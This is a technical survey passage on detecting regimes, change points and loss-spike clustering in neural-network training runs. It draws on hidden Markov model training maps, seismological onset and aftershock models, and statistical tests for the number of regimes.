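Hu and colleagues appear to have been the first to fit a hidden Markov model to training runs. At each checkpoint they computed 14 statistics of the weights, rather than using the loss. These included the weights' mean and variance, their L1 and L2 norms (two measures of overall size), and the average singular value of the weight matrices, which measures how much the matrices stretch their inputs. They standardised each statistic within each run. For most tasks they trained 40 copies of a network that differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data.

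Each state has its own mean and covariance for the 14 statistics. The number of states was chosen to give the lowest Bayesian information criterion (BIC) on a held-out fifth of the runs, which led to three to six states per task. The fitted model gives a training map, a diagram of the states and the moves between them. Clustering the checkpoints without regard to their order needed 10 to 16 clusters, and a hidden Markov model of the L2 norm alone needed 5 to 15 states.

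One task was addition modulo 113, which the networks grok. Every run started in state 1 and reached low loss in state 3. The fastest runs went straight from state 1 to state 3, while others passed through state 2, and the slowest of the featured routes passed through state 5 and then state 2. Compared with state 1, the L2 norm of the weights was 1.68 standard deviations lower in state 3, but only 0.59 lower in state 2 and 2.08 lower in state 5. Runs whose weights shrank too little or too much at first took longer to generalise.

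Hu and colleagues call states 2 and 5 detours because some runs skip them and the runs that visit them tend to learn more slowly. To find such states, they regressed each run's convergence time on the share of its checkpoints spent in each state. The regression explained 98% of the variation in convergence time for modular addition, but part of that fit is automatic. If one state covers the period after a network has generalised, the time spent in the other states is almost the same as the convergence time. The existence of separate routes is therefore more informative than the close fit.

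Hu and colleagues removed the detours by putting back layer normalisation, a step that rescales the signals inside the network, and cutting the batch size from 2,048 to 256. The networks then learned about 30 times faster and all followed a single path of three states.

The opposite experiment created a detour in an 18-layer image classifier trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 categories. Training runs normally followed one path. Removing the classifier's normalisation and the shortcut connections between its layers split that path into a fast branch and a slow one. Runs on the fast branch converged after about 3,500 steps on average, and those on the slow branch after about 7,300. So the same task can produce a detour under one training setup and not under another.

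A map can also show a difference between runs that the loss does not. In five published training runs of the language model BERT, the average weight first moved in one direction in two runs and in the opposite direction in the other three. It later reached about the same value in all five runs. The loss fell at roughly the same rate in all five runs. It is unknown whether the difference affects what the models can do.

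### When the states only divide up a trend

The method can divide training into distinct states even when learning is smooth, as it did for the unmodified CIFAR-100 classifier. All 40 runs followed the same path through a chain of five states, and the L1 and L2 norms rose across every transition. The time runs spent in those states had no detectable relation to convergence time.

Like the break-dating methods, a hidden Markov model whose states have fixed means fits a slope as a series of steps. In the artificial record with no change point, the loss falls by 16.7 standard deviations of the noise over 10,000 readings. Dividing that fall into *K* equal steps leaves a squared error of about 231,000/*K*² in units of the noise variance. Each extra state adds roughly 25 to the total, counting BIC's penalty for its level and exit probability and the improbability of one more switch. The total is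 smallest at about 26 states, so BIC would favor about that many even though the record has no regimes. Hu and colleagues got far fewer states, presumably because each of theirs can have more than 100 parameters and its covariance can absorb some of the drift.

On a smooth path, a state label means only that a checkpoint's statistics are closest to that state's average, and a change of label doesn't mark an abrupt change in training. The labels are more informative when the path forks, because they then separate runs that behaved differently.

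A real transition can also happen without a change in the inferred state. On modular addition, the network stayed in state 1 the whole time it was memorising its training examples, even though its training loss fell almost to zero.

### Fifty language-model runs

van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, applied the method to language models. They added 45 runs to the public Pythia models, which gave them ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Each run lasted 143,000 steps and had 154 checkpoints. They used five states at every size, because that number was close to the best by BIC for all of them.

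Forty-eight of the fifty runs passed through the states in order without going back. The exceptions were seeds 3 and 4 of the largest model, which entered state 2 early, never made the usual move to state 3, and later returned to earlier states. These two runs also had loss spikes and sudden drops in test scores, so returning to an earlier state coincided with instability.

The ordinary transitions are harder to interpret. The table gives their average dates in thousands of steps.

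| Model size | 0 → 1 | 1 → 2 | 2 → 3 | 3 → 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 5 | 38 | 72 | 108 |
| 31M | 7 | 42 | 69 | 104 |
| 70M | 6 | 28 | 58 | 94 |
| 160M | 2 | 18 | 61 | 100 |
| 410M | 18 | 35 | 73 | 114 |

In the smallest model, the last four states each lasted 33,000 to 36,000 steps. We would expect such even spacing if a regime-switching model divided steady drift into discrete states. The first transition could be related to the formation of induction heads, which would fall at about steps 1,200 to 2,500 in these runs. But van der Wal and colleagues caution that the early transitions may be too consistent across seeds to test this link. If every run changes state at the same step, nobody can check whether runs whose heads form later also change state later.

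For the largest model, a regression of final test scores on the number of checkpoints spent in each state explained 99% of the variation between seeds. This is less impressive given that there were only ten runs, two of them bad, and seed 4 alone accounted for roughly four-fifths of the variation.

In a better test, the states learned from each of three smaller model sizes (31M, 70M and 160M) explained at least 96% of the variation among the 410M runs, although those learned from the 14M runs explained only 18%. Someone could therefore learn the states from small runs and apply them to a larger one. However, the prediction became reliable only after at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps, or 84% of the computing.

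### From a map to an alarm

Van der Wal and colleagues report that the two bad runs left the usual path long before their test scores fell. But they drew the training map after every run had finished, and the failed runs helped define the states that distinguish them, so this doesn't show that anyone could have used the map to spot the trouble early.

The model's input can itself depend on later checkpoints. Hu and colleagues standardised each statistic with a mean and standard deviation taken from up to 1,000 checkpoints of the same run, and an engineer at checkpoint 50 would not have those values. Smoothing also uses later readings. In the worked example, the smoothed probabilities would put the change at reading 1, but an alarm set to sound at a probability of one half would not sound until reading 3. Neither study measured a false-alarm rate or a detection delay, so neither gives an average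 run length to compare with a control chart's.

Regime-switching models can still be used online. Hamilton has published a recession index every quarter since 2005, using only the data available at the time. The index classifies each quarter after the next quarter's figures come in, about four months later, and it has matched the official recession dates closely. The equivalent for training would be to estimate the states on finished runs, fix the standardisation in advance, and run only the filter on the new run.

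*Leap+Verify* (McEntire, 2026) uses a simpler method to label regimes during a run. Every 50 steps, it feeds the same 100 sentences to the network and compares the network's internal activity with that at the previous check. High similarity counts as stable, low similarity as chaotic, and anything between as a transition. In training runs of 2,000 steps, a 124-million-parameter model was chaotic at 4% of checkpoints and a 1.5-billion-parameter model at 64%. The thresholds come from earlier runs, so the method can label each checkpoint without data from later in the run. But each label rests on a single comparison, as on a Shewhart chart, and the learning rate was falling over most of the run, which by itself makes successive checkpoints more alike. McEntire uses the labels to decide when to extrapolate the weights and does not test the labels as warnings of failure.

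An online filter would still have trouble with a new kind of failure. Its probabilities always add up to one over the states it already has, so it would assign the new fault to whichever state fitted least badly, perhaps with high confidence. To catch some of these failures, an engineer could add a separate alarm that goes off when the filter's predicted density for a reading falls below a threshold calibrated on healthy runs. A very low density means that none of the known states explains the reading well.

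## How do seismologists tell an onset, an aftershock and a changed rate apart?

When an alarm goes off, an engineer has to work out when the problem began and whether it is new or follows from an earlier disturbance. Seismologists answer the same questions about earthquakes. They time the arrival of each wave to a fraction of a second. They also model how one earthquake sets off others, which helps them judge whether a month with many earthquakes means something underground has changed.

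### Detecting an arrival

The usual detector compares the signal's average energy over a short window of *S* readings (STA, for short-term average) with its average over a long window of *L* readings (LTA):

$$R_n=\frac{\text{STA}_n}{\text{LTA}_n}=\frac{\frac1S\sum_{i=n-S+1}^{n}x_i^2}{\frac1L\sum_{i=n-L+1}^{n}x_i^2}.$$

The signal *x* is the ground motion for an earthquake and could be the loss minus a running baseline for a training log. Rex Allen built an automatic picker around this ratio in 1978, using an energy measure that also responds to how fast the signal changes. *Automated Event and Phase Identification* (Küperkoch, Meier and Diehl, 2011) applies Allen's picker to nearby earthquakes with windows of 0.1 and 5 seconds.

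Suppose the windows hold 5 and 100 readings, and the amplitude triples, so the average energy rises from 1 to 9. The ratio of average energies is 2.4 after one reading at the new amplitude, 3.6 after two and 5.6 after four. A threshold of 3 triggers an alarm at the second reading and a threshold of 5 at the fourth, so the choice of threshold shifts the apparent arrival time. *PhaseNet* (2018), which introduces a neural network for picking arrivals, counts this bias as a weakness of the older method.

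The ratio rises when a disturbance starts, then falls as the long average catches up. In the example, it falls back to 3 after 25 readings even if the energy stays at 9. After a burst of 50 readings and ten quiet ones, the long average is still so high that a second, identical burst raises the ratio to only 1.7. Latto, Turner and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the systematic reconnaissance of seismic signals from glaciers and ice sheets*, call such a period of reduced sensitivity a shadow zone. Giving older readings steadily less weight in the averages shortens the shadow zone. Latto and colleagues also run several pairs of windows at once and take the highest ratio, which helps detect events of different lengths.

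Seismologists check a trigger before treating it as an earthquake. Allen's picker discards signals that end too soon, and a local network typically declares an earthquake only when three or four stations trigger within a few seconds. An engineer could similarly require both the loss and the gradient norm to trigger. That would be weaker confirmation, because both come from the same batch of data, whereas each station has its own background noise.

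### Dating the onset

A second method, the AIC picker, dates the onset more precisely. It takes its name from the Akaike information criterion and divides a window of *N* readings into noise and signal. Simon, Simons and Nolet (2020), in *Multiscale Estimation of Event Arrival Times and Their Uncertainties in Hydroacoustic Records*, derive it by fitting one Gaussian distribution to the first *k* readings and another to the rest. Apart from constants, minus twice the log-likelihood of the best fit is

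$$A(k)=k\ln\hat\sigma_1^2+(N-k)\ln\hat\sigma_2^2,$$

where the two variances come from the readings before and after the split. The picker chooses the *k* with the smallest *A*.

Take the eight readings 1, −1, 1, −1, 3, −3, 3, −3.

| Split after reading | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A* | 11.1 | 9.6 | 8.8 | 10.3 | 12.2 |

The minimum falls after reading 4, which is the correct split. The mean is zero on both sides, so a test for a jump in the mean would not detect a change there.

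Maeda (1985), in *地震波自動処理システムにおける読み取りおよび評価* ("Reading and Evaluation in an Automatic Processing System for Seismic Waves"), tested the method on seven days of records from a Japanese network. For nearby earthquakes, about 85% of the automatic arrival times for the first wave were within 0.05 seconds of the manual ones.

Weak changes are harder to date. Simon and colleagues simulated a million records of 1,000 readings in which the variance doubled halfway through. The picked time was 3.8 readings late on average, with a standard deviation of 25. They also averaged all the candidate times, weighting each by e^(−Δ/2), where Δ is the amount by which its *A* exceeds the minimum. This removed the average lateness and reduced the standard deviation to 21.

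The picker works only if the window contains exactly one onset. *A* has a minimum even in pure noise, so the picker always reports an onset. It can also pick the wrong point when a disturbance ends inside the window. Suppose 1,000 readings have variance 1, except for a burst of variance 9 from reading 301 to reading 500. *A* is about 833 for a split at the start of the burst and 718 for one at its end, so the picker would report the end as the onset. If the window stopped at reading 500, it would find the start.

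For this reason, seismologists run a detector before the picker. In the version Küperkoch and colleagues describe, the picker searches 12 seconds of the record, starting 8 seconds before the detector's trigger. It also predicts each reading from the preceding few and applies the formula to the prediction errors, which makes it suitable for correlated noise.

An engineer could do the same after a CUSUM alarm, searching for the onset in a window that runs from a stretch known to be healthy to just after the alarm. An error of 25 steps matters little when checkpoints are 250 steps apart. However, the onset gives only the latest checkpoint worth trying, and an earlier one may be needed. The K2 Team's largest run kept failing when restarted from a checkpoint saved before its loss had changed.

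### Aftershocks

A large earthquake is usually followed by smaller ones, at a rate that declines in a regular way. Fusakichi Omori described the pattern in 1894, and Tokuji Utsu later generalised it to

$$\text{rate}(t)=\frac{K}{(t+c)^p},$$

where *t* is the time since the main shock and *p* is usually close to 1. With *p* = 1 and a small *c*, the rate on day 10 is about a tenth of the rate on day 1.

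Yosihiko Ogata's ETAS model (epidemic-type aftershock sequence), published in 1988, applies this law to every earthquake. Kumazawa and Ogata (2014), in *Nonstationary ETAS models for nonstandard earthquakes*, write the expected rate at time *t*, given everything that has happened so far, as

$$\lambda(t)=\mu+\sum_{t_i<t}\frac{k_i}{(t-t_i+c)^p},\qquad k_i=K_0\,e^{\alpha(M_i-M_{\min})}.$$

The constant μ is the rate of background earthquakes, which no earlier event in the catalogue triggered. The sum adds a contribution from each past earthquake, which occurred at time *t*ᵢ with magnitude *M*ᵢ. Each contribution is scaled by *k*ᵢ and decays over time. *M*ₘᵢₙ is the smallest magnitude in the catalogue, and α controls how many more aftershocks a large earthquake triggers than a small one. The model does not distinguish main shocks from aftershocks, so an aftershock can have aftershocks of its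 own.

The branching ratio *n* is the average number of earthquakes that one earthquake triggers directly. Those trigger *n*² more between them, and so on, so a background event leads on average to a family of

$$1+n+n^2+\dots=\frac{1}{1-n}$$

events, including itself. At *n* = 0.8, that makes five. The total is finite only when *n* is below 1.

Families vary greatly in size. If the number of direct aftershocks per earthquake follows a Poisson distribution with mean 0.8, about 45% of background events trigger nothing, and roughly one family in 20 has at least 20 members. A catalogue with a constant background rate will therefore contain long quiet stretches and sudden bursts.

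The same is true of counts over long periods, whose standard deviation is 1/(1 − *n*) times what it would be for independent events. This affects claims about when loss spikes occur. The K2 Team's 32B run had 105 spike episodes, 52% of them in the first 40% of training. If spikes were independent and equally likely throughout, a share that far from 40% would arise only about 1% of the time. If the branching ratio *n* were 0.8, 52% would be only half a standard deviation from 40%, and even at *n* = 0.25 the difference would not be significant at the 5% level.

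### Testing for a changed rate

To find a real change in the rate, seismologists first allow for the aftershocks that the model expects. They replace each event's time *t*ᵢ with a transformed time,

$$\tau_i=\int_0^{t_i}\lambda(u)\,du,$$

which is the number of events the model expects by then. This clock runs fast during an aftershock sequence and slowly in quiet periods. If the model is right, the events arrive on the new clock as a Poisson process, meaning independently and at a constant average rate of one per unit. *Assessment of Point Process Models for Earthquake Forecasting* (2013) traces the idea to work by Meyer in 1971, which Ogata applied to ETAS in 1988.

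If a model fits well, a plot of the running count against transformed time is roughly a straight line of slope 1. Suppose a model fitted to the first part of a record predicts 40 events in the next part, but only 20 occur. The Poisson standard deviation is √40, or about 6.3, so the shortfall is about three standard deviations. Seismologists call such a shortfall relative quiescence. It can occur even when earthquakes are becoming more frequent, if the model predicted still more aftershocks from a large earthquake.

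A formal test fits one ETAS model to the whole record and compares it with separate models for the periods before and after a candidate date. Kumazawa and Ogata score each model by the Akaike criterion (minus twice the log-likelihood, plus 2 per parameter, with lower scores better) and add 2*q* to the two-period score to correct for choosing the date from the data. ETAS has five parameters, so splitting the record improves the score only if it raises the log-likelihood by more than 5 + *q*. The penalty *q* grows with the number of earthquakes and is zero if the date came from outside the data. Economists who search for a break make the same kind of correction with Andrews's higher limits.

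*Changes in seismicity in a volcanically active region of the Izu Peninsula* (2024) uses this test and also reports an uncertainty interval for the date. It converts the likelihoods of all candidate dates into probabilities that add up to one and takes the central 68% as the interval.

Kumazawa and Ogata let both the background rate μ and the triggering strength *K*₀ vary over time, with a penalty on rapid variation. Separating the two would be useful in training, where a rise in μ would mean that more disturbances were starting independently, perhaps because of new data, while a rise in *K*₀ would mean that each disturbance was triggering more subsequent ones.

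### Changes that come from the recording

The rate of recorded events can also change because the recording has changed. When a network adds stations, it records small earthquakes that it used to miss, so the catalogue shows an increase even if earthquakes have not become more frequent. R. E. Habermann drew attention to such man-made changes in 1987. Even a fixed network misses small aftershocks just after a large earthquake, because the large waves hide them. Kumazawa and Ogata think these missed aftershocks explain much of the fitted value of *c*, which flattens the aftershock rate at the start.

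Training logs have several equivalents. In the first phase of the flagship K2 run, half of the spike episodes lasted four steps or fewer. If the team had switched to logging every tenth step, each of those episodes would have had at most a 40% chance of appearing in the log, so the spike rate would have seemed to fall sharply. One spike can also hide another, because the K2 definition keeps an episode open until the score has stayed low for three steps, and a second disturbance before then isn't counted separately.

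A change in testing protocol can make a benchmark score jump. *K2-Horizon* plots pre-training and mid-training results with different markers because their testing protocols differed, and it warns against treating the gap between the two curves as a performance gain. The flagship's step counter also restarted at one for the second phase, so sorting the combined log by step number would interleave two phases with different normal losses.

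Replayed steps are the most awkward case. Abandoned branches account for 184 of the 267 spike episodes in the flagship's first phase, and a raw log would contain a burst of spikes wherever engineers kept restarting from a bad checkpoint. Deleting the abandoned branches would undercount spikes, because the team abandoned many of them for spiking. A better record would keep every executed step in order and label each with its branch and the checkpoint it came from.

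Seismologists can often deal with a change in their network by counting only earthquakes large enough for the old instruments to have recorded. Similarly, an engineer can thin the denser part of a log to match the sparser part. If an apparent change then disappears, it probably came from the change in logging.

### Scoring alarms against a fair opponent

Time spent under alarm uses resources even if nobody stops the run. For example, an alarm might make the training program save checkpoints more often for the next 500 steps. The Molchan diagram, named after the seismologist Georgy Molchan, suits this kind of alarm because it plots the share of events that the alarms missed against the share of time they covered. Alarms at random times give a straight line from (0, 1), where there are no alarms and every event is missed, to (1, 0), where the alarm is always on. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence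 and Geophysical Insights for Earthquake Forecasting* (2025) summarises a method's curve by the area above it, which is 0.5 for random alarms.

With few events, a method can fall well below the line by luck. *A paradigm for developing earthquake probability forecasts based on geoelectric data* (2019) uses a test by Zechar and Jordan that compares the number of hits with a binomial distribution. If alarms cover 20% of a run with ten spikes, the chance of catching at least four by luck is 12%, and at least five, 3%, so a method would need five hits to pass at the 5% level.

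That calculation treats events as independent, which makes random alarms too easy to beat when events cluster. Suppose a run of 250,000 steps has 100 spikes, 60 of them within 500 steps of an earlier one. A rule that raises an alarm for 500 steps after every spike covers at most 20% of the run and catches 60% of the spikes. It looks at least three times as good as chance, but it uses only the times of past spikes. A gradient-norm alarm with the same score might add no information beyond those times, because the norm also tends to be high just after a spike.

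A clustered reference model makes the comparison fairer. The horizontal axis then shows the share of events that the reference model expected during the alarms, instead of the share of time under alarm. In effect, the diagram measures alarms in transformed time. If an ETAS-type model expected 60% of the spikes in those 50,000 steps, the simple rule would show no skill. The critical review *Earthquake precursors in the light of peroxy defects theory* (2017) describes a related check in a study of magnetic signals, where the researchers reran their prediction method with past earthquakes in place of the magnetic anomalies.

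The diagram leaves out the losses from switching an alarm on and off. Molchan and Keilis-Borok (2008), in *Earthquake Prediction*, point out that when the goal changes, choosing the best decision at each moment may not produce the best overall strategy. This would matter for an alarm that pauses the training run, because many short alarms could cause greater losses than one long one.

### What an ETAS fit to loss spikes would test

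An ETAS model of loss spikes would measure time in executed steps and use the logarithm of a spike's peak score as its magnitude. Its branching ratio would estimate the share of spikes triggered by earlier spikes. If the ratio were near zero, a recent spike would be no reason to expect another, and the engineer should look for separate causes. If it were near 0.8, preventing one background spike would prevent five spikes on average, and the best time for extra checkpoints would be just after a spike. The fit would also show whether larger spikes trigger more spikes. The K2 Team's planned change of data would suit the two-period test, which would need no correction for searching because the date is known.

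The K2 Team's model of when spikes begin includes some of the same components, but only as controls, so that clustering alone would not make the gradient norm look predictive. The model's modest result for the norm is therefore better evidence than a comparison with random alarms.

A high branching ratio would not prove that spikes trigger further spikes. A network in a fragile state could have several spikes in a row even if none of them affected the next, and an ETAS model with a constant background rate would attribute the cluster to triggering. Earthquake catalogues have the same ambiguity, since a flow of magma or fluid can set off a swarm that looks like a run of aftershocks.

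Engineers can replay a training run, which gives them a way to separate the two explanations. In the flagship run, a deep rollback eliminated the repeated spike near step 199,540, but new spikes still appeared a few hundred steps later. The eliminated spike cannot have triggered them, so a lasting weakness in the network is a better explanation in this case. With enough replays from the same checkpoints, a team could measure triggering directly by comparing how often later spikes occur with and without the first one.

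## What if the number of regimes is unknown?

You have to choose the number of regimes before fitting a hidden Markov model, though not before fitting an aftershock model. The standard test for comparing two models doesn't work for deciding whether a hidden Markov model with *K* + 1 regimes improves on the fit of one with *K* by more than chance would.

### Testing for one more regime

The standard test doubles the gain in log-likelihood and compares it with a chi-squared distribution that has one degree of freedom per extra parameter. The theory behind this test assumes that the extra parameters have definite values even when the smaller model is right, and that the likelihood falls smoothly around those values.

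Suppose growth has a single regime with mean *m*. A two-regime model can reproduce it by giving both regimes the mean *m*, which leaves the transition probabilities free to take any value. It can also set the probability of entering the second regime to zero, and then that regime's mean can be anything. The likelihood therefore has flat ridges instead of a single peak, and the fitting procedure can choose whichever second regime best fits the noise. A probability of zero is also at the edge of its permitted range, where the chi-squared theory fails for a separate reason.

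Rodriguez-Rondon and Dufour (*MSTest*, 2024) tested Hamilton's original data for a second regime with a different mean. Twice the gain in log-likelihood from adding the regime was 4.83. A chi-squared table gives a *p*-value of 0.03 if the new mean is the only extra parameter, or 0.18 if the two transition probabilities count as well. They instead simulated 99 records from the fitted one-regime model, fitted both models to each, and ranked the real gain among the simulated ones. This gave a *p*-value of 0.30, so the apparent second regime could easily be noise.

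*The Likelihood Ratio Test under Nonstandard Conditions* (Hansen, 1992) gives a test for a second regime that doesn't require the exact distribution of the test statistic. The test tries a grid of values for the second regime and the transition probabilities, divides each gain in fit over the one-regime model by its standard error, and keeps the largest result. If there is only one regime, no other values fit better on average, so any gain is random. Hansen worked out how big the largest random gain is likely to be, which gives an upper limit on the *p*-value. The test is cautious, so it can miss real regimes, and the grid soon becomes too large to search as more parameters switch. On US output data, the test could not reject a model without regime switching in favour of Hamilton's regime-switching model.

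Carrasco, Hu and Ploberger's 2014 test requires fitting only the one-regime model, then checks whether that model's parameters seem to vary over time. For a Gaussian record whose mean may switch, this means checking whether nearby residuals are correlated. The test is as good as any at detecting small changes in very long records. But it depends only on the variance and correlation of the varying parameter, so slow drift can trigger it as well as switching. A rejection would therefore be weak evidence that a training run has distinct regimes.

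The table gives *p*-values for one regime against two in US output, from Rodriguez-Rondon and Dufour.

| Test | Mean switches, 1951–84 | Mean switches, 1951–2010 | Mean and variance switch, 1951–84 | Mean and variance switch, 1951–2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated likelihood ratio | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| Carrasco, Hu and Ploberger | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| Hansen's bound | 0.46 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

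The tests agree on the longer sample only when the variance can switch too. The variance of US growth fell permanently in 1984, so a single break could explain that result without any recurring state.

Kasahara and Shimotsu (2018), in *Testing the Number of Regimes in Markov Regime Switching Models*, extended the theory to testing *K* regimes against *K* + 1 for any *K*, and proved that simulating from the fitted *K*-regime model gives valid *p*-values in long records. They also showed that, for Gaussian readings, the smallest detectable difference between regimes can shrink only as fast as the eighth root of the record's length grows, so halving it can take 256 times as much data, compared with four times in an ordinary test of a mean.

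### Choosing by a penalty

Most researchers avoid these tests and choose *K* with the Akaike or Bayesian information criterion (AIC or BIC). As in break-dating, the penalty per parameter is 2 for AIC and ln *n* for BIC, where *n* is the number of readings. An extra state therefore improves the criterion only if it raises twice the log-likelihood by more than the penalty for its added parameters. AIC is designed to select a model that predicts new data well, while BIC is designed to select the model most likely to be true.

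If each state has its own mean and variance, a model with *K* states has *K*² + *K* parameters, so going from two states to three adds six. The third state lowers AIC only if it raises the log-likelihood by more than 6. With 5,000 readings, it lowers BIC only if it raises the log-likelihood by more than about 26.

Both criteria assume that one of the candidate models is right, or nearly so. If the model is slightly wrong about the readings within a state, an extra state can usually correct some of the error. The resulting gain in log-likelihood grows in proportion to *n*, but BIC's penalty grows only with ln *n*. In a record of 5,000 readings, a third state has to improve the fit by 0.005 nats per reading for BIC to select it. In a log of 1.1 million steps, less than 0.00004 is enough, so BIC will add states to correct errors too small to matter.

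Pohle, Langrock and colleagues (2017) demonstrated the effect in *Selecting the Number of States in Hidden Markov Models*, using artificial records of an animal's step lengths. Every record had two true states, one with short steps and one with long steps. In seven of the eight scenarios, the data also had a feature that the fitted models ignored. For each scenario, they generated 100 records of 5,000 readings and fitted models with two to five states. The table shows how often each criterion chose two states. ICL, the integrated completed likelihood, resembles BIC but also favours states that overlap little.

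| Feature the models ignored | AIC | BIC | ICL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outliers (0.5% of readings) | 0% | 30% | 58% |
| Heavy tail in one state | 0% | 0% | 26% |
| Switching that depends on time of day | 0% | 14% | 100% |
| Differences between animals | 3% | 79% | 96% |
| Visits whose chance of ending changes with age | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Switching that depends on the last two states | 0% | 2% | 92% |
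| Correlated readings within a state | 0% | 5% | 100% |
| None | 37% | 100% | 100% |

BIC always correctly chose two states when the model was correctly specified, but usually added a third when the model was misspecified. ICL did much better in the misspecified case, mainly because the two true states were easy to tell apart. ICL does worse than BIC when the true states overlap.

Training logs have several of these features at once. Loss spikes are outliers, the noise has heavy tails, and drift in the data mix makes neighbouring losses correlated. Pohle and colleagues met several such problems in real data on a muskox in Greenland, whose movements were recorded hourly for almost three years. Biologists expected three or four kinds of behaviour, but AIC and BIC were both lowest with nine states, the most that Pohle and colleagues tried. The models' errors also showed a daily cycle that none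 of the models had included.

A better penalty can help when outliers lead AIC and BIC to choose too many states. *Improved order selection method for hidden Markov models* (2024) reports simulations with three true states and some outliers, in which AIC and BIC chose four states in all 100 trials. The paper's preferred method, which also penalises states that are rarely visited or nearly identical, chose three every time.

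Pohle and colleagues doubt that any automatic rule for choosing the number of states will work in general. They recommend deciding on a plausible range in advance, looking at what each extra state captures, and checking the remaining errors. They use selection criteria only as a guide, and if several models seem equally suitable, they recommend reporting them all. In a training log, examining each extra state would quickly reveal one that contains only loss spikes.

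### Leaving the number open

Bayesian methods can avoid fixing *K* by allowing an unlimited number of states and estimating how many appear in the record. The best-known version for recurring states is the sticky HDP-HMM (hierarchical Dirichlet process hidden Markov model), which Emily Fox and colleagues published in 2011. They used it to identify who spoke when in recorded meetings, without specifying the number of speakers in advance.

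The model gives every possible state an overall weight. The first state takes a random share of the total, the second takes a random share of what is left, and so on, so later states tend to have tiny weights. Each state's transition probabilities then vary around these shared weights. If state *j* has weight *β*ⱼ, its expected chance of continuing is

$$\frac{\alpha\beta_j+\kappa}{\alpha+\kappa},$$

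where *α* controls how closely the transition probabilities follow the weights and *κ* is the stickiness. With *β*ⱼ = 0.2, *α* = 5 and no stickiness, the chance of staying is only 0.2. The older model without *κ* tends to split one real state into near-copies and flicker between them. Setting *κ* = 45 raises the chance of staying to 0.92. Fox and colleagues also let the readings in each state follow a mixture of distributions, which deals directly with the heavy tail in the second row of the table above.

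Such a model's estimate of the number of states should still be treated with caution. Jeffrey Miller and Matthew Harrison proved in 2013 and 2014 that a related family, Dirichlet process mixtures, does not converge on the true number of components. In one of their examples, all the data come from a single Gaussian, yet the estimated probability that there is one component falls to zero as data accumulate.

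The prior explains much of this. At a common setting, the prior probability that all *n* readings share one component is 1/*n*. The probability that one reading has its own component and the rest share another is 1/(*n* − 1), slightly higher because any of the *n* readings could be the odd one out. The data usually fit this second arrangement almost as well, since a typical reading fits nearly as well in a component of its own.

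These theorems don't cover the sticky HDP-HMM. They assume that the order of the readings is irrelevant, and they fix the parameter that governs how readily new components appear, whereas Fox and colleagues estimate theirs. Stickiness also makes states with only one reading unlikely. The theorems therefore don't prove that the sticky model overcounts states, but it could, because its prior always leaves room for another one. Mixtures that overcount can still estimate the overall distribution of the data well, so the result is a reason to be careful when interpreting the count, not a reason to avoid the model.

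### Tracking the time since the last change

An engineer monitoring a training run rarely needs to know the total number of regimes. Ryan Adams and David MacKay's 2007 method, Bayesian online change-point detection, tracks the run length *r*, the number of readings since the last change. It keeps a probability for every possible run length and requires a hazard *H*, the chance of a change after any given reading.

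When a reading *y* arrives, the method computes its density *f*ᵣ(*y*) for each run length, using only the last *r* readings to predict it. The run then either grows by one or resets to zero:

$$P_{\text{new}}(r+1)\propto P(r)\,f_r(y)\,(1-H),\qquad P_{\text{new}}(0)\propto H\sum_r P(r)\,f_r(y).$$

Dividing by the total makes the probabilities add up to one.

Suppose the noise has standard deviation 1, the hazard is 0.01, and the mean of each new segment comes from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 3. After nine readings that average 0, the run length is 9 with probability 0.99 and 0 with probability 0.01 (ignoring other values). The next reading is 3, which has density 0.0066 if the old segment continues and 0.080 if a new one has begun.

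- The old run grows to 10, with weight 0.99 × 0.0066 × 0.99 = 0.0064.
- The new run grows to 1, with weight 0.01 × 0.080 × 0.99 = 0.0008.
- The reset to 0 has weight 0.01 × (0.99 × 0.0066 + 0.01 × 0.080) = 0.00007.

Dividing by their sum gives the third column of the table. The fourth adds a second reading of 3.

| Time of the last change | Before | After one 3 | After two 3s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the nine readings | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.27 |
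| Just before the first 3 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.70 |
| Just before the second 3 | – | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Just after the second 3 | – | – | 0.01 |

If the second reading had been 0, the probability of no change would have risen back to 0.97, so the method can dismiss a modest one-step spike. In this version, the probability of a run length of exactly zero always equals the hazard, because the new segment has no readings yet. An alarm should therefore sum the probabilities of several short run lengths.

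The calculation requires a hazard but not the total number of changes. A lower hazard slows detection, as it does for the regime-switching filter. The detector also needs a model of the readings within a segment. A wrong model can produce false detections, although some robust versions of the detector tolerate outliers better.

Titsias, Sygnowski and Chen (2020), in *Sequential Changepoint Detection in Neural Networks with Checkpoints*, tested whether the method could detect task switches from the loss of networks learning a sequence of image-classification tasks. Each task lasted at least 500 steps. The detector modelled the loss in each segment as Gaussian with an unknown mean and variance, and used a hazard of 1 in 500. A detection counted as correct if it was within five steps of a real switch, and the score was the number of correct detections divided by the number of distinct changes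 that were either real or reported.

On the simplest sequence, which used pairs of handwritten digits, the best score was 0.71 with 10 images per batch and 1.00 with 50. On a harder sequence, where each switch replaced only one of five image categories, the best score was 0.07 with 10 images per batch and 0.96 with 100. Averaging the loss over more images makes it less noisy and closer to Gaussian.

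Titsias and colleagues had to make the detector wait 100 steps after each detection because it otherwise reported many false changes around a real one. This would happen if the loss jumps at a switch and then falls as the network learns the new task, since the detector assumes a constant mean.

Their own method scores new data with a frozen checkpoint and tests for a break in those scores. On the harder sequence with 20 images per batch, its result was 0.80, while the Bayesian detector's best was 0.43. Because the checkpoint's weights don't change, its scores have a flat baseline, which a training loss lacks. But the method can detect only changes in the data, because the checkpoint doesn't gain the new abilities that the network gains in training.

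### When a training run needs a count

A known number of regimes is the easiest of the three classical assumptions to give up. CUSUM and Bayesian detectors don't use the number, and penalised break-dating estimates it. The number is needed mainly for a map of states shared by many runs, where it depends on the chosen measurements as much as on the network. Hu and colleagues found six states in 40 runs of modular addition when they used 14 statistics of the weights, but 15 states in the same runs when they used only the L2 norm.

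The number of states BIC chooses also depends on how often the loss is sampled. If only every tenth loss of the artificial record with no change point were kept, BIC would choose about 13 states instead of about 26, although the underlying curve is the same.

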